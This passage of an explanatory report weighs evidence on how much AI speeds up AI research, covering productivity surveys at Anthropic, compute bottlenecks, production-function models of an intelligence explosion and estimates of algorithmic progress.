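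Kwa's weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth what it used to be. AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, developers produced 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code per finished task when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 with a factor of 1.83 for this extra length and a smaller speed-up for important code than for trivial code. But longer programs probably don't explain most of the rise in output per person at Anthropic. AI already wrote most of the code there in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level over the next two quarters.

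Researchers may also write code that does very little for their research. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming every dependency between the tasks in a project and redoing all of a project's statistics just to check one result. The model assumes that people divide their time to best advance research, but some may spend more time coding just because it has become fun.

Kwa still thinks an uplift of about 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagree. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and they now produce eight times as much code, uplift reaches 2 only if the average line is worth at least half as much as before, so that the amount of useful code has risen at least fourfold. If coding took only a third of their time, the same increase would give an uplift of exactly 2 even with every line worth as much as before.

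However, the model leaves out any help AI gives with the rest of the work. If thinking, reading and analysis also went 1.3 times faster, the first estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

### Greenblatt on the fourfold claim

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research questions the fourfold productivity figure from Anthropic's poll of 130 people. Read strictly, the figure means that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if every employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Greenblatt considers this very unlikely and guesses that the true figure was about 1.55.

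Other readings are much weaker. One is that the company is as well off as if it had four times as many employees, which is worth less because extra people get in each other's way. Another is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. That reading has the same fault as the four years of bug fixes, because without AI, people would have chosen different work.

Anthropic tried to avoid that fault by asking about projects that people would have worked on regardless. METR suspects that respondents still thought of the tasks they now do, many of which they took on because AI made them easy. The wording fairly addresses Greenblatt's complaint that nobody knew what the survey had asked, but the 130 people who answered the poll on the messaging service Slack may not have read the question carefully.

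Kwa's uplift estimate of 2.5 and Greenblatt's of 1.55 are closer in method than they appear, and differ mainly over how much the extra code is worth. Kwa's simple formula gives 1.55 if the new code is worth 2.4 times the old output in total, rather than eight times. Part of the gap could also be real growth, since Greenblatt was writing about the model of early spring and Kwa used code figures for the following quarter. But even the first quarter's figure, 5.8 times as much code, would give an uplift of 2.4 if all the code were counted at full value. Anthropic has the records that could settle how much the extra code is worth.

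Greenblatt and Anthropic also agree that labour uplift doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments need chips as well as people. Greenblatt estimates that even a true fourfold uplift would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Greenblatt doubts this and estimates that it would take about a fivefold uplift.

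### METR's review of Anthropic's survey

Surveys can also make AI look weaker than it is. In February 2026, Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 staff members, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. On the key question, Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

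METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer. The survey's introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the key question referred to abilities that the company didn't expect to see.

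Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't question the other 11 in the same way, so the follow-up could only push the result towards lower risk. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a no.

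METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research. It recommended that the survey use a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. METR also pointed out that replacing researchers was the wrong threshold, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still set the direction, and the survey might not detect this.

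METR recommends surveying managers or people who study productivity, rather than the researchers and engineers themselves, about productivity. Managers deciding whether to spend money on more AI or more staff have a reason to compare what each delivers.

### What companies could measure instead

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures in March 2026, several of which would fill gaps in this evidence. One is how researchers divide their time. Software could sort what appears on their screens by activity, and a large shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing agents and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation.

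Time records would also test Kwa's argument. They would show how much of the week coding used to take, which is the *β* in the formula, and whether its share has since moved towards 17% or 83%. They wouldn't measure how useful the work was or include ideas people had away from work. Staff might reasonably object to software that monitors their screens.

The capital share of research spending is easier to collect because companies already keep the accounts. It is the percentage of all research spending, including salaries, that goes to computing. If a company spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on staff and other costs, the share is 60%. If computing rises to $1.6 billion the next year and the rest stays the same, the share becomes 80%.

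That could mean that AI is taking over work from people, but the company may instead have trained a bigger model or paid more for chips. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest also recording what the computing is used for. If most of the extra billion went to running coding and research agents inside the company, automation would be the more likely explanation. It would be even more likely if this internal use grew faster than the computing that serves customers, since that would rule out general business growth as the explanation.

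Another proposal is for companies to regularly take a random sample of AI-written code and analyses, and record how many had defects, how serious the defects were and how long they took to find. This would show whether repairs rise in proportion to the eightfold increase in code. Chan and colleagues favour controlled experiments that compare people using AI, people without it and AI working alone. If AI alone did better than people assisted by AI, that would mean people were holding the work back.

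The number of researchers a company employs is a poorer guide to how much AI speeds them up than it seems. The company might need fewer researchers as AI takes over their tasks, but it might also hire more, because each one becomes more valuable while some essential work still needs a human.

All of these measures can mislead when one human task limits the pace of all the rest. A company could automate nearly all its research and see little acceleration, then automate the last task and speed up dramatically, while most indicators barely moved. By Amdahl's law, if AI did its share of the work 100 times as fast as people, automating 90% of the work would make research about 9 times as fast, and automating the remaining 10% would make it 100 times as fast.

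## Computing power for experiments and diminishing returns

Researchers who write code several times faster have more ideas ready to test, but they still test them on the same chips. These tests take up most of a developer's research computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released.

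Research labour may become plentiful long before chips do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. An agent uses roughly half a million tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so the company could run agents equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level models will cost no more to run than today's. How much faster AI would improve depends on how well the extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

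### Two formulas for research effort

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. Let *L* be research labour, *K* experiment compute and *R* the resulting research effort, all set to 1 today. The Cobb-Douglas function multiplies the inputs, each raised to a power:

$$R = L^{a}K^{1-a}$$

The weight *a* represents the importance of labour. With equal weights and fixed compute, research effort grows with the square root of labour, so adding labour always helps, but by less each time. Four times the labour gives twice the research effort, and 100 times the labour gives ten times the effort.

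The constant-elasticity function, usually called CES, adds the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, this time between labour and compute:

$$R = \left(aL^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

As *σ* approaches 1, this becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Below 1 they are complements, and a fixed supply of compute sets a ceiling. With *σ* at one half, equal weights and compute fixed at 1, the formula simplifies to

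$$R = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/L}$$

Four times the labour now gives only 1.6 times the research effort, and no amount of labour gives more than twice the effort. This is Amdahl's law again, because experiments are half of the work and don't speed up.

| Elasticity *σ* | 4 times the labour | 100 times | 900 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
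| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2 | 10 | 30 | no limit |
| 2 | 2.25 | 30 | 240 | no limit |

The rows barely differ at four times the labour, so today's uplift is weak evidence about the value of *σ*. But *σ* would matter a great deal if agents multiplied labour a hundredfold.

Estimates of progress also depend on the weight given to labour. Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold uplift would produce 1.75 times the progress, which fits a Cobb-Douglas function with a labour weight of about 0.4. Anthropic's more pessimistic view implies a weight of about 0.2.

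### Estimating how well labour replaces compute

Studies of other industries give elasticities of substitution between about 0.45 and 0.87. Tom Davidson (2025) calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that, with equal weights on labor and compute, these would cap the pace of software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's. But AI research may be quite different from manufacturing, because researchers can test ideas on small models, while a factory can't test a new washing machine at a thousandth of its size.

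Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. They used prices to estimate how easily these companies can replace people with chips. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of computing, a company that can do this easily will buy a lot more computing per employee. This percentage increase is the elasticity.

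Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. A test at nearly full size takes more compute as the largest models grow, so they divided each company's research compute by its training compute. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative, but the result is consistent with zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

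The two results would lead to opposite forecasts, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-full-size experiments constant, even though that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. The estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs implies that research compute was nine times training compute, not a third of it. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio was constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

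The finding that labour and compute are substitutes is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way, their estimate of the elasticity of substitution fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 means that compute sets a ceiling on what additional labour can achieve.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence inconclusive and suggest experiments to improve it. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI agents instead of extra staff. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) says the evidence for a bottleneck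 in experiments, data or anything else isn't overwhelming, and that it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A company with 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined a company that replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times the cognitive labour. Its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the recent rate, and it would have enough extra chips to run the copies.

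The researchers estimated that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. With equal weights, that corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.5 and 0.93, which implies a bottleneck, though not necessarily a severe one. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so extra labour wouldn't speed up progress enormously.

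They disagreed about how much better the copies could use the chips they had. One thought that good researchers already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can get. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a company that picked more of those could gain a lot. A third said that some experiments run perfectly but answer a misguided question, and that avoiding those would save a lot of compute.

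The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much research. The interviewers found all five participants through their own professional networks, and Forethought thinks the group best represents researchers who expect fast progress. Their answers are still useful because they had run this kind of experiment themselves, whereas most estimates of *σ* come from studies of factories.

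### Ideas get harder to find

Even with unlimited chips, research would face diminishing returns, because later improvements tend to take more work. For example, developers could remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and they have already corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. METR found this pattern when it used agents to speed up NanoGPT training. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

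Chan and colleagues use a standard equation for this, leaving compute aside at first. *A* is software quality, for example how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and *E* is the effective amount of research labour:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

$$g = \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

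The parameter *λ* measures the return to having more researchers work at the same time. Doubling research labour multiplies the growth rate of software quality by $2^\lambda$. In Ord (2026), *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, *λ* is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With the same researchers, each doubling of software quality divides its growth rate by $2^\beta$.

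Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *kA* for *E*, where *k* is a constant, gives

$$g = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Doubling software quality has two opposing effects. It enlarges the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^\lambda$, and it makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by $2^\beta$. Growth accelerates only if *λ* exceeds *β*, that is, if the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, called the returns to research effort, exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration because it needs no increase in chips or human staff.

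Chan and colleagues work through a case with *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times as fast and takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

If *λ* were 0.7 and *β* were 1.0, each doubling would take 23% longer than the one before. The first would again take 4.5 months, but ten doublings would take more than 11 years, and by then progress would be an eighth as fast as at the start. Full automation could still make research much faster than it is today, but it wouldn't sustain that initial speedup.

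The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between *λ* and *β* determines how quickly. Chan and colleagues' *λ* of 1.40 is above Ord's limit of 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Halving both parameters would leave *r* at 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

### Estimates of the returns

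Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing *λ* and *β* separately. When software quality improves at a steady rate, the two effects must cancel, so

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of software quality}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used published papers to represent research effort in several fields of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used staff numbers instead, and measured software quality mainly by the reduction in computing needed to run a model at a given level of performance. This measure is more relevant here because that reduction determines how many AI researchers can run on the same chips. Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates, including Davidson and Thomas Houlden's for computer vision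 and one by Epoch AI researchers for computer chess.

| Field | Estimate from | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Mainly the cost of running models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

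Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range, the one for language models, is entirely above 1. That range depends on a count of language processing papers, which leaves out useful work from other fields, such as a computer vision technique that the transformer uses. If research in those fields grew more slowly, the true return would be higher.

Ho and Whitfill also used the growth rates of OpenAI's computing spending and staff, giving computing a weight of two thirds. Their figures work out to an *r* of about 0.96, around half the estimate from papers.

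The estimates could also be too high because developers increased compute enormously over the same years, and some of the improvements credited to better software may have worked only because the models were larger. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists tested this kind of equation on growth of a few per cent a year, not on a workforce that grows a hundredfold.

The derivation above assumed that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli drops that assumption and finds that AI must improve in two ways for acceleration to last. It must need less computing power to run, or the fixed supply of chips can't support a growing AI workforce. It must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or the work left to people will slow the research. The return on each kind of improvement must exceed 1. In Tadepalli's main estimate, it is 1.07 for reducing the computing power AI needs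 and 3.45 for taking over tasks.

When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli says this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, and the model leaves out experiment compute. The model's more reliable finding is that running costs were the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations. This suggests that the cost of using AI for research tasks at scale matters more than a lag in the range of those tasks it can do.

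### Adding the bottleneck back

Fixed experiment compute makes the condition much harder to meet. Under Cobb-Douglas, labour contributes only in proportion to its weight, so acceleration requires

$$a\lambda > \beta$$

Equal weights halve Chan and colleagues' *λ* from 1.40 to 0.70, well below their *β* of 1.01, so progress would slow down with each doubling instead of becoming ten times as fast in a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing makes up about two thirds of research spending and use that share as computing's weight, since a company that spends sensibly will spend more on the input that matters more. Labour's weight is then one third, which cuts their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all of their estimates below 1.

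If *σ* is less than 1, research effort eventually reaches its ceiling, and only *β* matters. Progress could keep accelerating after that only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because in that case a fixed number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion.

### Ways around the bottleneck

The strongest reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given capability takes half the compute to train, a lab can run twice as many experiments with it on the same chips. Labour and experiments then both grow with *A*, and the condition returns to *λ* > *β*. This holds even when they can't replace each other at all, because neither becomes scarce relative to the other.

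However, the model that a lab wants to improve also gets better. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training run, efficiency doesn't help, because the lab can still run only as many as before. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade. Experiments close to that size therefore became scarcer, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. The number of researchers rose steeply over the same period, which may have made up for the loss, but that would mean that labour can replace large experiments.

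Labs could also run smaller experiments, which use little compute. Forethought's interviewees said that these experiments are usually limited by the time needed to write the code, so agents should help with them most. Some methods work only at large scale, though. A lab that learned to get reliable results from models a thousandth of full size could run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that this would be a one-off gain. For progress to keep accelerating, the lab would have to find ways to learn from ever smaller models.

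Better research judgement would get more out of each experiment. Agents could stop failing runs early and check designs for mistakes before using any chips. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. The production functions above include the number of workers but not their skill. But this reply depends on models acquiring research judgement, which they had been slowest to show.

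Some improvements, such as better scaffolding and instructions, need few experiments. Davidson argues that a company needs only one productive route that avoids the bottleneck, and guesses that *σ* is between 0.83 and 1. Davidson estimates that in that range, compute would matter little until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. In the table above, 900 times the labour gives a speed-up of between 10 and 30 across that range, which suggests that compute would matter sooner. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

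In a comment on Davidson's article, a reader questions these ceilings. Suppose that only one person, Bob, worked on AI, and that he thought ten times as slowly as a normal researcher. If the equal-weights formula started from Bob's output, billions of superhuman researchers could barely go four times as fast as him, though today's companies plainly go much faster. A ceiling of 2 or 4 therefore assumes that labour and compute happen to be in balance today. If labour were the scarcer input, with a weight of 0.9, the ceiling at an elasticity of one half would be 10 instead of 2.

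### The time each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in rounds. Ord calls the time between rounds the generation time. In the continuous version, software quality becomes infinite by a certain date if *r* is above 1. For example, if the first doubling took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

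Ord proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. If no round could take less than a month, there would be at most 12 a year, each with a finite gain. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each round could bring a larger gain than the last. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, but developers can improve a model several times after its main training without starting again.

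### Whether today's models meet the condition

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. One more point on the index takes roughly 15% more effective compute. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if a model that scores one point higher increases research effort by at least 15%.

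Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If staff became four times as productive between the two models, as in Anthropic's survey, each point added about 9% to their productivity. That is below the threshold, even though the survey figure is probably too high and counts only labour. With Greenblatt's figure of 1.75 instead of four, each point would have added less than 4%.

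These figures are averages, and recent points have probably added more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still tripled each year, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7%, so even the average of 9% would exceed it.

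## Algorithmic progress and its share of capability growth

Whether AI's help with research can sustain its own acceleration depends partly on how fast algorithms were already improving. Published estimates of that rate range from about 1.6x to 60x per year. Some of that spread is statistical noise, but much of it arises because studies measure different things under the same name.

### Progress as compute saved

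Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They fix a level of performance, such as a score on an exam, and track how much training compute a model needs to reach it. If the requirement falls from $F_1$ to $F_2$ over $t$ years, the yearly factor is

$$g = \left(\frac{F_1}{F_2}\right)^{1/t}$$

If reaching a score takes 900 units of compute in one year and 100 units two years later, the factor is 3 a year. Many sources give a halving time instead. A halving time of eight months equals a factor of $2^{12/8}$, or about 2.8 a year.

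Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, compares two OpenAI models. The small model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does far better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Ho uses the MMLU results of OpenAI's models to estimate software progress at a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Ho prefers the term "software progress" because the gain includes the effect of better training data as well as better methods.

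The same idea gives a formula for effective compute. Let *T* be training compute and *A* algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 for the methods of some starting year:

$$\text{effective compute} = A \times T$$

A model trained on 100 units with methods three times as efficient as the old ones has an effective compute of 300. It should perform like a model that used the old methods and 300 units. Yearly growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

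$$\ln g_{\text{total}} = \ln g_A + \ln g_T$$

The logarithms matter because the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by roughly the same amount each time effective compute doubles. Cunningham and colleagues equate one point with 15% more effective compute, so a doubling adds four or five points.

### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

The estimate that most forecasts have used comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error *L* at guessing the next word from its number of parameters *N* and its amount of training data *D*:

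$$L = L_0 + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

They then replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a model with a billion parameters in 2023 could perform as well as one with many billions in 2012. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective model size and effective data. For example, if effective data doubled every 12 months and effective model size every 28 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

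"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated, from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every 8 months. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.8 to 6.3 each year. Growth in compute contributed more than algorithms to the improvement in performance over the period.

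A recalculation with updated data has since widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The method also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a co-author of several related studies, objected that this is false and can bias the result badly. If the companies with the most chips also have the best methods, the fit can't separate the effect of chips from the effect of methods. By Whitfill's calculation, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", the true growth could be as much as nine times slower.

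The *Rosetta Stone* study of 2025 avoided part of this problem by using the capability index and comparing models made to the same recipe. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* like this:

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

The slope *k* measures how much capability rises with compute *F*, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Within each family of Meta's LLaMA models, the models differ in size but share a recipe, so only *F* changes and the differences in capability give *k*, which averaged 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

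The result is very sensitive to the slope *k*. The LLaMA 2 models gave a slope of 0.20 and a factor of 4, while the LLaMA 3.1 models gave a slope of 0.12 and a factor of 20. The factor rises because algorithms must explain more of the improvement if compute explains less. Across the model families, the confidence intervals for the factor ranged from 1 to 50.

This method also estimates how much of capability growth comes from algorithms. On the study's scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, and algorithmic progress would have added about 0.3 units a year without any extra compute. Algorithms therefore account for about half of the growth, though the share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths.

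The highest estimates measure a different quantity, the yearly fall in the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a subjectively weighted average across capability levels and finds a fall of about 60-fold per year. According to Epoch AI, the median of its author Aaron Scher's estimates is 16-fold per year, and his overall guess is 20-fold.

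Catching up to an existing model is easier than building it first, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the large model, or teacher, with about 3% of its training compute. Efficiency estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which makes distillation look like an enormous gain. But distillation doesn't let a company that already has the best model build a better one.

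Estimates of algorithmic progress may agree only by accident, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known figures of about 3 to 4 times a year. One, from Epoch AI, is about the compute needed to train a model. Another is based on the falling price of using models, adjusted for cheaper chips. A model can become much cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

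The evidence is also hard to interpret because so few models are comparable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models implies algorithmic progress of about 244 million times ($5^{12}$) a year.

### Data and reinforcement learning

If efficiency improved tenfold each year, it would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. But the two models have broadly similar architectures, so something else must explain much of the improvement.

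Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily or generate with other models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by taking a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and training small models from scratch with combinations of the two. At their largest scale, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

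When Patel and Han moved from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025, the combined gain was 1.57 times a year. That comes to about 15 times over the six years, less than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give. Their tests were fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and carefully filtered data probably helps a small model more than a large one. Patel and Han think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

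Neither they nor the 2024 study measured reinforcement learning, which has brought many of the gains of the past two years. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and first appeared in late 2024. Epoch AI researchers estimated that the first reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with ten times the compute on some science and mathematics tests. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares the gain on those tests to the gain from the transformer. But reasoning models cost more to run, and companies publish too little about the compute they use for reinforcement learning for anyone to calculate a yearly rate of progress.

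Ho's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress across all training, including reinforcement learning, is about 10× per year. Ho says this estimate might change from day to day.

| Estimate from | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index | 6 | 1–50 (95%) |
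| Scher | Cheapest model at each level | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 (one standard deviation) |

The range in the last row is narrow partly because it comes from a controlled experiment and partly because it covers a narrower question. For the best models, the factor is probably at least 2 and could plausibly be 10.

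### Why faster research raises total growth by less

Suppose, purely for illustration, that training compute grows 4 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. Effective compute then grows 12 times a year. Now suppose that AI makes algorithmic progress twice as fast, so that one year brings what used to take two. Efficiency grows 9 times a year and effective compute 36 times. Capability follows the logarithm, so its growth rate rises by a factor of only

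$$\frac{\ln 4 + 2\ln 3}{\ln 4 + \ln 3} = \frac{3.58}{2.48} \approx 1.44$$

An index that used to gain 15 points a year would now gain about 22.

More generally, let *s* be the share of growth that comes from algorithms and *m* the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up. If compute keeps growing as before, then

$$\text{acceleration} = 1 + s(m-1)$$

In the example, *s* is 0.44. Doubling the growth of capability would take algorithmic progress about 3.3 times as fast.

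Published estimates differ considerably on how much capability growth comes from compute and how much from algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress among the best models to compute. It estimates that their training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers contributed a 7.5-fold gain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that training compute grows 4-fold a year and effective compute 10-fold, which implies a 2.5-fold annual gain from algorithms. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute grows 5-fold a year, which, combined with Ho's guess of a 10-fold annual gain from algorithms, would give algorithms the larger share.

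| Split | Growth in compute | Growth from algorithms | Algorithms' share | Acceleration if algorithmic progress doubles | Algorithmic speed-up needed to double total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Secret Sauce* | 5,000 in all | 7.5 in all | 19% | 1.19 | 6.2 |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 4 a year | 2.5 a year | 40% | 1.40 | 3.5 |
| Illustration | 4 a year | 3 a year | 44% | 1.44 | 3.3 |
| Epoch AI's figures | 5 a year | 10 a year | 59% | 1.59 | 2.7 |

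The first row probably understates how much a leading company gains from algorithms. The 7.5 figure excludes methods that developers keep private, and the same study found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

A shortage of experiment compute dilutes the effect further. If a fourfold labour uplift only doubled algorithmic progress, as in the equal-weights Cobb-Douglas case, capability would grow 1.44 times as fast on the illustrative split and 1.19 times as fast on the compute-heavy one, so growth in the index might still look almost normal.

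Unlike Amdahl's law, this dilution does not cap how much overall progress can accelerate. If algorithmic progress became ten times as fast, overall progress would be five times as fast under the illustrative split, and compute growth would hardly matter.

### Growth without research automation

If AI gave researchers no help, the index in the example would still gain 15 points a year. If people also stopped finding better algorithms, extra compute alone would still add more than eight points a year. If training compute kept growing 5 times a year until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

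Not every recent advance came from more training compute. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it put its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 0.56 units higher in the *Rosetta Stone* study, about a year's normal progress.

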